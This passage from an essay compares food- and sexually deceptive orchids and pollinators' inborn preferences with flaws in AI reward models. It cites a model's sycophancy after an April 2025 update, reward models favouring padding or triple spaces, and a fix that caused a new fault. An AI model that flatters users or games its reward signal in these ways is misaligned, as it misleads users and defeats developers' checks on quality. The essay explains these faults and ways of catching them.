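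The pressure reaches the developer only if users recognise that an answer is bad. They can often tell when code doesn't run, but they may not notice a false detail in a history answer, and they may enjoy undeserved praise. In April 2025 the reactions of ordinary users counted in favour of the update, so at first the pressure supported the flattery it should have limited.

A bee can be misled by a flower that gives a little nectar but too little to be worth the trip, much as a user can be misled by a flattering answer. The bee eventually returns to the nest with less food. But the loss from flattery may appear much later, for instance when someone acts on bad advice, and both the user and the company may fail to connect it with the answer.

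### What deception costs pollinators

If deception harmed insects enough, natural selection should favour those that avoid it. There is little evidence on whether this happens, and Schiestl and Johnson note that few studies have measured how pollinators' senses and inborn preferences affect their survival and reproduction.

Bees probably lose little to food-deceptive orchids. Suppose a bee makes 1,000 visits in a day, three of them to empty orchids. With the values used above, 1,000 full flowers would give it 4,000 units. It misses a meal of 5 units at each empty orchid, or 15 in all, which is less than 0.4% of the total. The share could be higher for a queen in cold spring weather, when few plants are in flower and she may make fewer trips.

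An insect without its inborn preference would avoid this 0.4% loss but might be worse off overall. The evidence that a preference for violet helps bumblebee colonies collect nectar is thin, but even a benefit far smaller than the one Raine and Chittka measured would outweigh the loss.

The harm sexual deception does to insects is better known. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, list cases in which male insects waste sperm on flowers, prefer a flower to a real female, or break off mating to inspect a flower. Some die inside flowers that trap them. Males of several species learn to avoid the flowers, but it is unknown whether this ability evolved in response to deception or is part of how they search for mates.

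Lehtonen and Whitehead built a mathematical model of how deceiver and receiver evolve together. Female signals vary around an average, and a male accepts any signal within a certain distance of it. The deceiver's signals vary around their own average, which may be near the females' or far from it. If the male narrows the range he accepts, he rejects more deceivers but also more real females. His success is the chance that an encounter leads to a real mating, divided by the average time and energy he spends per encounter.

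Comparing two males illustrates the trade-off. One accepts signals within two standard deviations of the females' average, and the choosier one accepts only those within one. The comparison assumes that half of the signals come from deceivers and that the penalty for rejecting a signal is a tenth of the benefit of a real mating. The table shows the results of the model's formula for a rough copy, whose average is one standard deviation from the females', and for a perfect copy.

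| Deceiver's signal | Cost of being fooled, relative to a mating | Less choosy male | Choosier male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough copy | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Rough copy | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Perfect copy | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A less choosy male does better when being fooled does him little harm, because he misses fewer females. Being choosy helps when the harm is large and the copy is rough, but not when the copy is perfect, because he then rejects females at the same rate as deceivers. Lehtonen and Whitehead found that deception persisted in most of the settings they tried. Males often became choosier for a while, then stopped being choosy as the copies improved. The males won only when deception did a lot of harm to both sides.

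The model is about mating, so it doesn't transfer directly to food. A male who rejects a real female may lose one of very few chances to reproduce, whereas a bee that skips a full flower can go to the next one. Being choosy should therefore harm a bee less, but so does being fooled, and learning already prevents much of the harm from being fooled. The limited harm from being fooled makes it plausible that inborn preferences in bees persist because selection against them is weak.

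An evolutionary response is more likely in the hoverflies, because they lose offspring and can't learn from the loss. Researchers could compare hoverflies from areas with and without *Epipactis veratrifolia*. If females from areas with the orchid are less attracted to it, even when reared in the laboratory, selection has probably begun to reduce the attraction.

### Repair

Engineers can test a reward model for a particular fault, retrain or withdraw it, and try a correction on a copy before anyone uses it. But an insect's inborn preference changes only over many generations, as some insects leave more offspring than others.

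An individual bee corrects its own behaviour faster than a company corrects a reward model. It needs no test designed in advance, because it is looking for nectar and finds none. But the correction is lost when the bee dies, and the next generation emerges with the same inborn preference, whereas developers can copy a corrected reward model exactly and use it in every later training run.

Engineers also face the trade-off that Lehtonen and Whitehead describe between two kinds of error. A reward model that discourages padded answers can also reject good long ones, as some newer models do. Making the model stricter about a cue reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, developers have to give it better information about quality.

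Biologists use the term "index signal" for a signal that a sender can't easily fake because the quality it indicates also produces it. The closest equivalents in AI training are automatic checks of proofs, calculations and programs. These are also imperfect, since a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. No such check exists for tone, tact or the quality of advice.

A repair can also start a new round of exploitation. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill and give the example of pregnancy in primates. The mother's body used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable, and embryos evolved to produce a hormone that mimics it. Mothers then evolved to require more, embryos produced more, and the amounts are now very large. The length-penalty experiment is a small example from AI training, in which one correction led to a different fault.

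An arms race requires both sides to change. Orchids have clearly changed to suit insects, but there is little evidence that pollinators have evolved to resist food deception, and Jasim and colleagues warn against inferring coevolution from a match between a plant's features and an animal's preferences. Developers do change their reward models in response to what policies exploit, so an arms race is easier to see in AI than between orchids and bees.

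All of an engineer's options depend on noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy, users were the first to notice the goblins, and a typo revealed the preference for triple spaces. John and colleagues quote the business writers Bryar and Carr, who recommend regularly checking every measure against something independent of it. Without such a check, they write, "assume that over time something will cause it to drift".

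The check has to be independent of the reward model and, for flattery, also of the flattered person's immediate reaction. Experts can verify facts, and researchers can check later whether advice helped. Both take far longer than clicking a thumbs-up button, so a policy may have trained on millions of scores before the first results arrive.
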